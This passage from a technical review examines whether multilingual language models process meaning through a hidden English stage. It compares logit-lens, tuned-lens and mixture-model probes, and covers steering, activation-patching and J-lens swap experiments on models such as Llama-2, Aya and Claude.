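A word can show up in a lens without affecting the output, so Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote. They did this by adding directions, called steering vectors, to the hidden states as the models generated text. To make a model write about love, for instance, one can subtract its hidden state for "hate" from its hidden state for "love" and add a multiple of the difference.

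They built such vectors for 72 target words from example sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They then gave the models open-ended prompts and added two vectors, one for the topic and one for the output language. A trial succeeded if the generated sentence contained the target word without stuttering or turning into nonsense. In general, English topic vectors worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. For example, a vector made from English sentences steered French text better than one made from French sentences.

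Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts had the same representation in every language, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. But English vectors could steer better even then. The models were trained on far more English than any other language, so their states for English sentences may be cleaner examples of the concept, and a vector built from them would then have less noise. Schut and colleagues also cite concurrent work by other researchers in which English vectors steered only about as well as target-language vectors, or slightly better.

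The vectors suggest that languages share much of the representation. Vectors for the same concept in different languages pointed in fairly similar directions, especially in the early middle layers, and part of the remaining difference came from the language used to build them.

Another experiment points the same way. Schut and colleagues took the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch and blended them in varying proportions:

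$$h = \alpha \, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1 - \alpha) \, h_{\text{English}}$$

If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, then blending two languages' states should leave the first part intact and mix only the second. The experiment covered many capitals and several languages. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. The models were also more likely to answer in English than in the other language.

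So their results are evidence for both a shared space and a pull towards English. They offer two ways to reconcile their view with that of Wendler and colleagues. A model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes. The tasks also differ, and a prompt with one correct next word may not engage the same processes as a sentence that could continue in many ways.

### Models with less English in their training

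Comparing Aya with Gemma leaves a lot uncontrolled, because the two models differ in much more than their languages. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, made a closer comparison in August 2024. They chose three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each:

- Llama-2, with 0.1 per cent Japanese in its training data.
- Swallow, which is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them Japanese and 10 per cent English.
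- LLM-jp, which its developers trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half Japanese and half English.

They used the same three tasks as Wendler and colleagues, with 166 sets of matching words in Japanese, Chinese, English and French. They fed the model the correct tokens one at a time, since many of these words take several tokens, and multiplied the probabilities the lens gave to each.

When the target language was Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers favoured English, and Swallow's showed both languages. In LLM-jp's middle layers, English almost disappeared on the repetition and cloze tasks. We should see this pattern if the bias towards English comes from the training data. The models aren't perfectly matched, though, because LLM-jp also has a vocabulary three times as large as Llama-2's, which gives it more room for whole Japanese words.

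LLM-jp also favored one of its main languages when translation involved neither. Japanese scored higher than English in the middle layers when the target was Chinese, and lower when it was French. Swallow used both languages throughout, usually with English scoring higher. Its results for translation between French and Chinese did not fit this pattern, with more Japanese when the target was French, and Zhong and colleagues could not explain why.

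To find out what changes when a model switches languages, one experiment used 30 pairs of English and Japanese words that were single tokens in Swallow. For each pair, it subtracted the hidden state at layer 26, near the peak for English, from the state at layer 40, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to a state at layer 26 changed the top words from English to Japanese words with the same meaning. Only a few of the 5,120 coordinates changed much, so language may occupy relatively few dimensions while meaning is spread over many.

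In July 2025, the group published a version that extended the work to models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making such a model. Models trained from scratch on a balanced mix mostly showed their own language from the early layers on. The exception was the French model, Lucie, which sometimes favoured English, probably because some of the English test words are also French words.

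English-centred models that were trained further in another language usually kept English as their main hidden language. For the Chinese and French models, this further training included no English. If English persists even then, a model's hidden language depends on its whole training history, and the mix of languages in its latest training data is a poor guide to it.

In translation, the balanced models often passed through more than one language. The probability first rose for a hidden language similar to the source, then for one similar to the target, and finally for the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "probabilistic cascade". This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that every input passes through a single pivot language.

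Both versions also examine whether the hidden language affects an answer's content. In one example from 2024, the models were asked in Japanese for the month when Japan's school year starts. Llama-2's middle layers favoured nine, for September, when American schools start. The right answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. September never appeared in LLM-jp and appeared in only one layer of Swallow.

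The 2025 version adds 49 questions about "our country". When asked in Japanese for our country's official language, Llama-2 answered "English", written in Japanese. The Japanese models gave the Japanese answer, which appeared far earlier in their layers. A user reading Llama-2's output would see fluent Japanese with an American assumption in it. We can't attribute this difference to the hidden language alone, because the Japanese models were trained on much more text about Japan, which could produce the same difference even if they used no Japanese internally.

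Also in July 2025, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues compared the smaller Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and a Chinese-adapted Llama-2 in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, using 54 translation tasks covering 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages were active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama-3.1 showed mostly English until near the final layers, and the Chinese-adapted model showed mostly Chinese.

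Trinley and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that balanced training leads to hidden processing in several languages at once. The support is only partial because English still had the highest probability in Aya. They report that Aya differed significantly from Llama in eight of the thirteen languages but name only seven, and English is not one of them. So the evidence is clearer that Aya has more of the other languages in its middle layers than that it has less English. Some of what was counted as Japanese may also be Chinese, since the two languages share characters and the researchers could not remove all the overlap.

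They found that the target language influenced the hidden layers more than the source language did. The presence of the target language changed the readings for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the source language. In a separate test on sentences that mixed two languages, the neurons most specific to mixed text were concentrated in Aya's last five layers. They caution that these neurons may respond to the mixing rather than to any particular language.

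### Results from 2026

The original result has held up on newer models, though the English stage is weaker in those with more multilingual training. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Because some words take several tokens, they summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word. They also excluded translations to or from English, so any English in the middle layers had to come from the model.

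Llama-2 often assigned a high probability to the English word. Aya did so less, and Apertus less still, with the target language's probability rising earlier and more consistently. Bayazit and colleagues also found that other ways of identifying a model's internal language show less English than the logit lens, so the size of the effect in all of these studies is somewhat uncertain.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (July 2026), Jinnai applied the logit lens to three models at the first token of their written reasoning. The models were Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, a Swallow version of it with further Japanese training, and CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai trained from the Swallow version to reason in Japanese. All three received science questions in English. Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than the other two. The Swallow version and CAT-Thinking were similar until the last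 few layers, where the Swallow version shifted to English and CAT-Thinking shifted away from it.

Jinnai also reports that CAT-Thinking opens 99.6 per cent of its reasoning on these questions with a stock sentence asking whether it may solve the problem. A lens on the first token therefore shows how the model starts that sentence, but reveals little about how it handles the science. This makes it weak evidence that the language of the reasoning is a late choice on top of similar hidden processing. The study also sorts tokens only into English and non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to separate. On inspection, Qwen-3 and the Swallow version showed many Chinese tokens, which would be unsurprising in models descended from a Chinese one. This is another sign that English is not the only possible hidden language.

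The most recent result changes how we should understand the English stage. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (November 2026) tested when a hidden state starts to carry a language and when it starts to carry the sentence's content. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2026 model Qwen3.5-9B.

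| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In all three models, a general signal for English appeared about halfway through the layers, one layer before the content did. The choice between closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, came much later. These depths are close to those in Llama-2, where English became dominant halfway through the layers and Chinese in the last eighth.

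The order is harder to fit into Wendler and colleagues' account. If English words come up because concepts lie near them, English should not appear before the concept does. An English default that the model later overrides would explain the early signal better. It would also fit the map of Llama-2, where the middle layers favoured English words in general. A model could also have both an English default and concepts stored close to English words.

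A one-layer gap is small, and the two stages were less distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, where the English signal built up over several layers. Qian and Scherrer also looked only at the last position of the prompt, where the content may appear later than at other positions. They tested models with at most 9 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. There is less evidence for much larger models, but "opposite" and "big" appeared inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it produced a Chinese answer, so the English stage is not limited to small or old models.

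## Whether different probes find the same hidden language

Most of the evidence for an English stage comes from the logit lens. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for this stage with a different tool and found only weak signs of it. In the middle layers of two multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM, no single language dominated.

The contrast with earlier results could come from the tools or from the models. English makes up about 30 per cent of BLOOM's training data, compared with almost 90 per cent of Llama-2's. In September 2026, Bayazit and colleagues held the models fixed and applied several tools to the same hidden states. They treat identifying the hidden language as a measurement problem, because researchers can only infer it and the answer may depend on the method they use.

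### Words and clusters

Bayazit and colleagues sort these tools, which they call probes, into two families. Decoding probes turn a hidden state into words and identify the language of those words. The logit lens and the tuned lens are decoding probes, as is the J-lens, which the study did not include. Representation probes instead compare a hidden state with the model's hidden states when it reads text in known languages.

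The representation probe in this study is a Gaussian mixture model, a method that Shani and Basirat introduced for this purpose. For each layer, the researchers run up to 100 prompts per language through the model and collect the hidden states. They compress these states by keeping only the directions in which they vary most, enough to preserve 98 per cent of the variance. They then fit a Gaussian distribution, or cloud, to each language's states. The probability that a new state $h$ belongs to language $\ell$ is

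$$q(\ell) = \frac{N_\ell(h)}{\sum_m N_m(h)}$$

where $N_\ell(h)$ is the density of that language's cloud at the point $h$, and the sum runs over all candidate languages.

Shani and Basirat fitted a mixture model to nine languages. In the middle layers, most languages received an average probability of about 0.1 on text in the other languages, with Hindi somewhat higher. They interpreted this balance as a sign of a shared space. But an even split among nine languages would give each 0.11, so the model may have separated the languages poorly. It still distinguished them to some extent, since the correct language received the highest probability for a little over half of the tokens, averaged across languages.

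The tokens that fell most clearly into another language's cloud were mostly punctuation marks and proper nouns. Between English and French, the nouns among them were mainly cognates, such as "decade", and borrowed words, such as "club". These words look alike in both languages, so they are poor evidence of translation between them.

### How one state can be both Turkish and English

A two-dimensional example shows how the two families can disagree. Suppose a model reads a Turkish sentence about water ("su" in Turkish). The first coordinate of its hidden state measures the concept of water. The second measures the language of the surrounding text, with negative values for English and positive values for Turkish.

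The rows of the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "water" and (0.6, 0) for "su", so neither word's score depends on the second coordinate. States from English text are centred on (1, −1) and states from Turkish text on (1, 1), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

At the state (3, 1), the logit lens gives "water" a score of 3 and "su" a score of 1.8, or probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. In the mixture model, the state's squared distance is 4 from the Turkish centre and 8 from the English one. Each cloud's density falls off as $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance from its centre. The Turkish cloud is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as dense at this point, which makes the probability of Turkish 0.88.

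Both calculations are correct. If the state moves to (3, −1), the mixture model switches to favoring English, at 0.88, while the lens still gives "water" 0.77. To decide which reading better describes the model's computation, we would need to know how the later layers use each coordinate.

### Measures of pivoting and agreement

Each probe ends with a set of probabilities over candidate languages. Bayazit and colleagues summarise these with four measures:

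- **Entropy**, here taken over languages instead of tokens, is $-\sum_\ell q(\ell) \log q(\ell)$.
- **Dominance** is the probability of the top language.
- **Pivot rate** is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the task.
- **Agreement** is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

Here is how they would apply to one Turkish prompt with three candidate languages, using invented probabilities:

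| | Logit lens | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Turkish | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| French | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy | 1.30 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Dominance | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Pivot | Yes, to English | No |

The two probes give different results for this prompt, both with fairly high confidence. A pivot here means only a mismatch between two languages. It need not involve English or be a stage the model has to pass through.

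The pivot rate also depends on the list of candidate languages. With 21 languages instead of 9, dominance was generally lower and pivot rates were higher, as one would expect when the same probability is divided among more languages. This makes pivot rates hard to compare between studies that use different lists.

### The same states under different probes

The study covers up to 12 models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages. It uses controlled prompts with a known answer, like those in the earlier studies, and open-ended prompts without one. The open-ended set includes 882 exam-style questions in ten non-English languages and sentences translated into many languages.

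Because open-ended prompts have no list of correct words to look for, Bayazit and colleagues used the lens to generate short continuations from the middle layers and ran a language-identification program on them. They applied the mixture model to the same five positions, starting at the middle of the prompt.

The raw logit lens gave English substantially more weight here than in the controlled tests, where the only options were translations of one word. The tuned lens shifted the weight to the language of the task. The mixture model also gave that language more weight than English, and it differed most from the logit lens on moderately multilingual models. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, for example, the logit lens still showed a strong English signal, while the mixture model already gave more weight to the language of the question.

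The tuned lens and the mixture model should not count as independent evidence against English as the pivot language. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and the mixture model is built from hidden states grouped by input language. When a model reads a Turkish question and continues in Turkish, both methods could therefore indicate Turkish even if the model uses another language in between. Translation prompts would separate the input language from the output language, but the study compares only decoding probes on those prompts.

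Pivots to English also appear under the mixture model. Aya-23 showed a pronounced but temporary rise in them, and Llama-2 pivoted to both English and other languages. Apertus pivoted almost entirely to languages other than English. In OLMo-2, the languages remained well separated through nearly all the layers.

Bayazit and colleagues tested whether the probes come to agree as a model learns by comparing ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, spanning about 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the mixture model gave confident readings from the first checkpoint, while the decoding probe's readings stabilised over the first 20 to 30 per cent of training. In Apertus, both probes' readings changed sharply between 20 and 40 per cent of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9.

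Agreement stayed low throughout training in both models, and was especially low in Apertus. Both probes were very confident in Apertus's late layers, so vague readings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two probes can both give English little weight on average and still pick different languages for the same prompt.

Bayazit and colleagues also expected instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, to shift the readings towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual. They found little systematic shift. The subject of the questions also made little difference.

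### Blind spots in the mixture model

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) describe a serious problem with the mixture model in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, so these results may not show that it corrects an English bias in the logit lens. They tested the method on 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They measured the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own language's, which should be high when languages share a space.

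The problem is in the compression step. Hidden states tend to cluster in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, and a few directions can account for nearly all the variance. In every model with a high score, the 98 per cent rule kept only two dimensions at the layer where the score peaked, even when the full state had 5,120.

Holmström and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the language of the text. In the high-scoring layers, it did no better than chance on the dimensions that the rule kept, but was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time on the ones it discarded. The states therefore still contained information about the language, but the compression had removed it before any cloud was fitted.

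The method can also miss sharing between languages. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English, both scored 0.03. Yet after fine-tuning on English examples, XGLM averaged 55 per cent on tasks in other languages, while OPT averaged only 41. XGLM's variance was spread over more than a thousand dimensions, so there was no low-dimensional subspace in which the languages' representations could overlap.

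Bayazit and colleagues use the same 98 per cent rule. They interpret low dominance in the early and middle layers of Apertus as a sign that languages mix there, but the compression could also lower dominance by discarding what distinguishes the languages. The two studies have no models in common, so it remains open which explanation is right for Apertus. A first step would be to count the dimensions that the rule keeps in each of its layers.

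Holmström and colleagues prefer a measure based on how often a state's nearest neighbours come from other languages. It works on the full state, and across the 21 models its rank correlation with performance in other languages was 0.90. But it measures how much the languages mix without identifying a language they mix towards, so it cannot replace the mixture model in a search for a pivot.

Some representation measures favour English because of how researchers set them up. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model's hidden states in each language with its states in English, and finds that they are more similar for languages with more training data. The paper says this suggests an English-centred pathway. But the comparison uses only English as a reference, so the same pattern would appear if well-resourced languages were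 all similar to one another and English were not special.

### The case that remains for an English pivot

The disagreement undermines the inference from "this state decodes as English" to "the model is working in English", because another reasonable probe can assign the same state to Turkish. Models may still have an English pivot. Bayazit and colleagues point out that no ground truth exists for a state's hidden language, so they cannot say which probe is more accurate. They also ran no causal tests.

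They also did not examine much larger models. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes that larger models have more language-specific neurons and therefore rely less on a shared space. If that is right, English could play a smaller role in the largest models than results from models with 8 billion parameters suggest.

People who believe in an English pivot can reply that the two families measure different things, and that only one of them bears on their claim. A model that has to continue in Turkish must keep some record of the language, and a mixture model can detect that record. The concepts could still lie closer to English words, as Wendler and colleagues proposed. The state (3, 1) in the example above fits this description. On this view, the cloud indicates the language of the text, and the lens indicates the language whose words are closest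 to the concept.

They can also point to evidence that does not depend on either family. Schut and colleagues generally steered models best with vectors built from English sentences. Qian and Scherrer also ran the logit lens on their patching prompts in Gemma-3-4B, and the English signal began at about the same layer as it did with patching. When the model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent near the end. Function words carry little of a sentence's content, so this fits a general default to English.

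That match is weaker than it looks because the source text in the Nynorsk example was English, so some of the signal may come from the prompt. The patching result has a similar limitation because the states that switched the output to English came from prompts for English output.

The reply also doesn't settle whether the lens produces English words only because of how the vocabulary is arranged. As with "flower" in the earlier toy model, "water" scores highest simply because of its row in the unembedding matrix. If real models work the same way, they could handle the concept identically whichever word lay closest. To test this, researchers would have to change the part of the state that decodes as English, leave the record of Turkish alone, and measure the effect on the Turkish output.

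## Changing hidden concepts to see what they cause

A lens reading cannot show whether the model uses what the lens found. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, which always hold the same number, and the later layers compute the answer as $2a$. A probe that reads $b$ will predict the answer perfectly, but setting $b$ to zero doesn't change the answer, whereas setting $a$ to zero does. Reading alone can't distinguish the two coordinates because they are equal until someone changes one.

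Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the J-lens research, compares an idle record like $b$ to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the J-lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction in the hidden states with an equal amount of the rugby direction, Claude named rugby. If the soccer direction had only been an idle record, Claude would still have named soccer.

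The English words in the middle layers need the same kind of test. Researchers have mainly either replaced a whole hidden state, which is called activation patching, or edited only a few directions within it.

### Patching a book into a lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out when Llama-2-7B selects an output language and when it selects a concept. They ran the model on pairs of prompts. Each prompt listed words with their translations, as in Wendler and colleagues' experiments, and ended at the opening quotation mark of the last translation. The source prompt went from German to Italian and the target prompt from French to Chinese. In their running example, the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon". Without patching, the model should complete the source prompt with "libro" and the target prompt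 with 柠檬.

They copied the source prompt's hidden state at the final quotation mark after a given layer over the state at the same place in the target prompt. The remaining layers then ran as usual. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, with 200 pairs of prompts, and measured the probability of both concepts in both output languages. A multilingual dictionary supplied the acceptable translations, so "magasin" and "boutique" would both count as French for "shop".

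| Layer of the patch | Most likely output | What the copied state brings with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing specific to its own task |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

"Limone" is an odd result because it isn't the correct answer to either prompt. It appears because the patch replaces only the state at the quotation mark. The French word for lemon is still present earlier in the target prompt, and later layers can retrieve its meaning through attention. A state copied at layer 13 already specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain a concept, so the model retrieves the concept of lemon from the target prompt. By about layer 16 or 17, the source run has already retrieved the concept of book, so the copied state contains it.

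The lack of any change up to layer 11 could mean that the state holds no information about the task yet, or that the patch fails. Dumas and colleagues checked this with states from nonsense prompts, which had the same format but paired random words in random languages. Patching these states at layers 0 to 11 did no harm either. At that depth, the state at the quotation mark seems to hold little more than a marker for where the translation goes.

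This order agrees with what Qian and Scherrer found in newer models, where a signal for English came one layer before the content. But the order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues point to parallel work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts, which found that the concept came before the language. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B produced "lemon in Italian" less often than Llama-2-7B did, which suggests that the two stages overlap more in those three models.

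### One concept averaged over five languages

These patches never produced the fourth combination, the book in Chinese. That left two explanations of how the model translates:

- **Separate.** The model represents the concept and the language independently. It needs one mechanism per output language, to turn a concept into a word.
- **Entangled.** Every concept comes attached to a language, so the model holds something like "German book". It needs a different mechanism for each pair of languages.

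Dumas and colleagues also patched a different position, the last token of the French word. They overwrote its states, from a chosen layer upwards, with states from the German word for book. For starting layers 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for book with high probability. Both explanations are consistent with this result, because an entangled model could switch to its German-to-Chinese mechanism.

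To separate them, the researchers averaged. They used five source prompts that all translated the same concept, from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then patched in the mean of the five states. If concept and language are separate, each state is a sum of a part $z_{\text{book}}$, which is the same every time, and a part $z_i$ for the language, and the mean is

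$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_i\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i$$

If concept and language are separate, averaging the five states keeps the concept at full strength and blurs only the languages. If they are entangled, the five states have no common part. Their mean then mixes five different representations of "book", each at a fifth of its strength, that compete for five translation mechanisms, and the translation should get worse.

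The correct Chinese word had a higher probability with the state averaged across languages than with a state from a single source prompt. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The German word "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but the Spanish "castillo" does not mean a lock, so averaging the two should strengthen the "castle" meaning. As a control, they averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples. This brought no improvement, so the gain comes from combining languages and not from averaging alone. They saw the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B.

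In another experiment, the researchers patched averaged states into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. Llama-2-7B then wrote definitions that matched the reference definitions about as well as the ones it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly better.

This is good evidence against the view that each language has its own space for concepts, at least for translating single words. It doesn't show how close the shared space lies to English, because averaging would preserve $z_{\text{book}}$ just as well if it pointed more towards the English word than towards any other. The test words were also easy cases, taken from a list of things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues mention "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as a concept that might behave differently.

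### Shared circuits in Claude and the semantic hub

A patch replaces thousands of numbers at once, so it cannot show which part of the state caused the effect. In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* made finer changes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers split its activity into features, components that each respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how the features affected one another.

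Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with features specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced smallness with heat, it gave a word for "cold". Replacing the language-specific features changed the language of the answer. So the model used the same features for smallness and opposites in each language. The researchers also found signs that English has a special status, because the shared features connected more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

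Wu, Yu and colleagues had tested a similar idea in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, from November 2024. They propose that models map different languages, and also code, images and sound, into one shared space that lies close to the dominant language of the training data. To test this, they derived a direction for positive or negative feeling from English words and added it to the hidden states while a model continued Spanish or Chinese text. The tone of the text shifted in the intended direction. Like Schut and colleagues' steering with English vectors, this shows that English-derived directions have an effect in other languages, but we would expect the same from a language-neutral space. The connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku are more specific evidence for English, because they let us compare English with other languages inside the same mechanism.

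### Replacing "big" with "long"

Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing the English part of a state on its own. They used the Chinese prompt that asks for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The J-lens shows English words in the hidden states before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"). When they swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" in those states, the answer changed to 长 ("long").

A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens directions in a state $h$. If $V$ is the matrix whose two columns are these directions, the amounts are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting mixture of the two. With $\sigma$ standing for the exchange of the two amounts, the new state is

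$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Everything at right angles to both directions stays as it was.

To illustrate the effect of a successful swap, suppose a state has three coordinates, for bigness, length and language, with negative language values for English and positive ones for Chinese. Before the swap, the state is (3, 0, 2), so it represents bigness strongly and records that the answer should be in Chinese.

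| Token | Its direction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | (1, 0, −0.5) | 2 | −1 |
| long | (0, 1, −0.5) | −1 | 2 |
| 大 | (1, 0, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |
| 长 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 4 |

The best-fitting amounts are about 1.83 for "big" and −1.17 for "long". They differ by 3, so swapping them subtracts 3 units of the "big" direction and adds 3 units of the "long" one. The two directions have the same language coordinate, so the changes to it cancel out and the new state is (0, 3, 2). The top word changes from 大 to 长, as it did in Claude, although the edit used only English directions.

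But the concepts in this example are not English. Bigness and length have their own coordinates, which English and Chinese words share, so swapping 大 (big) for 长 (long) would produce exactly the same new state as swapping the English words. The experiment on Claude shows that the concept behind the English reading helps determine the Chinese answer. To show that the concept itself is English, researchers would need to find that English swaps change Chinese answers more reliably than Chinese swaps do.

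Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises a related doubt in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's request. He says English tokens might top the list only because their rows in the unembedding matrix are slightly longer. He still thinks that, on balance, the results suggest Claude represents things in English by default, and he suspects that Chinese models use a mix of Chinese and English.

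### What the word "Spanish" controls

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal name for a language controls the language it writes in. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had to continue the passage, say whether its language changed partway through, name the language, or use it to answer another question. In the question's tokens, they swapped the passage language's J-lens direction with that of another language.

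| Task, for a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Spot an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Across eight passages, the answers that required naming or reasoning about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial. The continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. Yet the name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four kinds of task, so no one could have told from the readings alone that the model was using the word in only two of them.

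The swap didn't change the passage, so Claude could still have detected Spanish from the text both when continuing it and when naming its language. It didn't do so when naming the language. Claude therefore seems to have at least two representations of the language, one used to answer questions and another that keeps its writing in Spanish.

Some information the model uses never shows up in the lens. In a companion experiment with eleven passages, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke its own lines in about the right place. This requires some record of how many characters a line has, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

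### Steps that never reach the text

The language swaps involve information that the model could have taken from the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also studied steps that the model has to infer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer that the animal is a spider and then that a spider has eight legs. "Spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6.

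They repeated this with 50 similar two-step questions, each time swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative from the same category. A swap counted as a success if the model's top answer became the one that fits the new step. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent, as we should expect if the model computes the answer from the step. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if the direction for the step only worked because it contained part of the answer. For example, if the direction for "spider" overlapped with the direction for "8", swapping in "ant" could add some "6" and change the answer even if the model never used the spider as a step.

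Nanda considers a subtler alternative. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might represent a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, the need for a capital city, then add the two together to get "Paris" without first identifying France and looking up its capital. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely too. He also reproduced the paper's core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but found that swapping the step and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts, so the parallel explanation remains possible for those.

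A follow-up with 90 questions tested whether the success depends on choosing J-lens directions. The researchers built a representation of each step without the lens, by averaging hidden states over other prompts that imply the same step. They then split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest.

| What they swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the words | 60% |
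| The part of the averaged representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the step's J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but it produces most of the effect. The last row suggests that the part outside also acts mainly through the J-space, because later layers write the concept back into it.

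A model can also work through several unspoken steps in sequence. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42 about eight per cent further up the layers, and the answer, 49, near the end. In patching experiments, each number affected the answer at about the depth where it appeared. In a rhyming couplet, Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its hidden states before it began the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" in those states changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

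*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduced the spider reading on a much smaller open model, Gemma-3-4B. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. The explainer does not include a swap, so we don't know whether Gemma uses this step to reach its answer.

A step missing from a written trace is therefore no evidence that the model skipped it. A model can get from webs to eight legs by way of a spider without mentioning the spider in the text. These experiments show that models can do this when they have to answer straight away, but not how often they do it while writing out their reasoning. The examples of two-step questions are also in English, so they don't show whether a model that reads a French question would take its unwritten steps in English.

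Another result suggests that writing out steps does reduce the work done in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position while Sonnet 4.5 did a range of tasks. On school maths problems, its performance fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. The design may exaggerate the difference, however, because they spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply blocking the output. When a model writes out its reasoning, each intermediate result is at some point the next token, and the procedure would then leave it alone.

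### What a failed swap leaves open

Swaps failed in 30 per cent of the two-step trials on the larger models and in 46 per cent on Haiku 4.5. These failures do not show that the model skipped the intermediate step, because a swap can fail for several other reasons.

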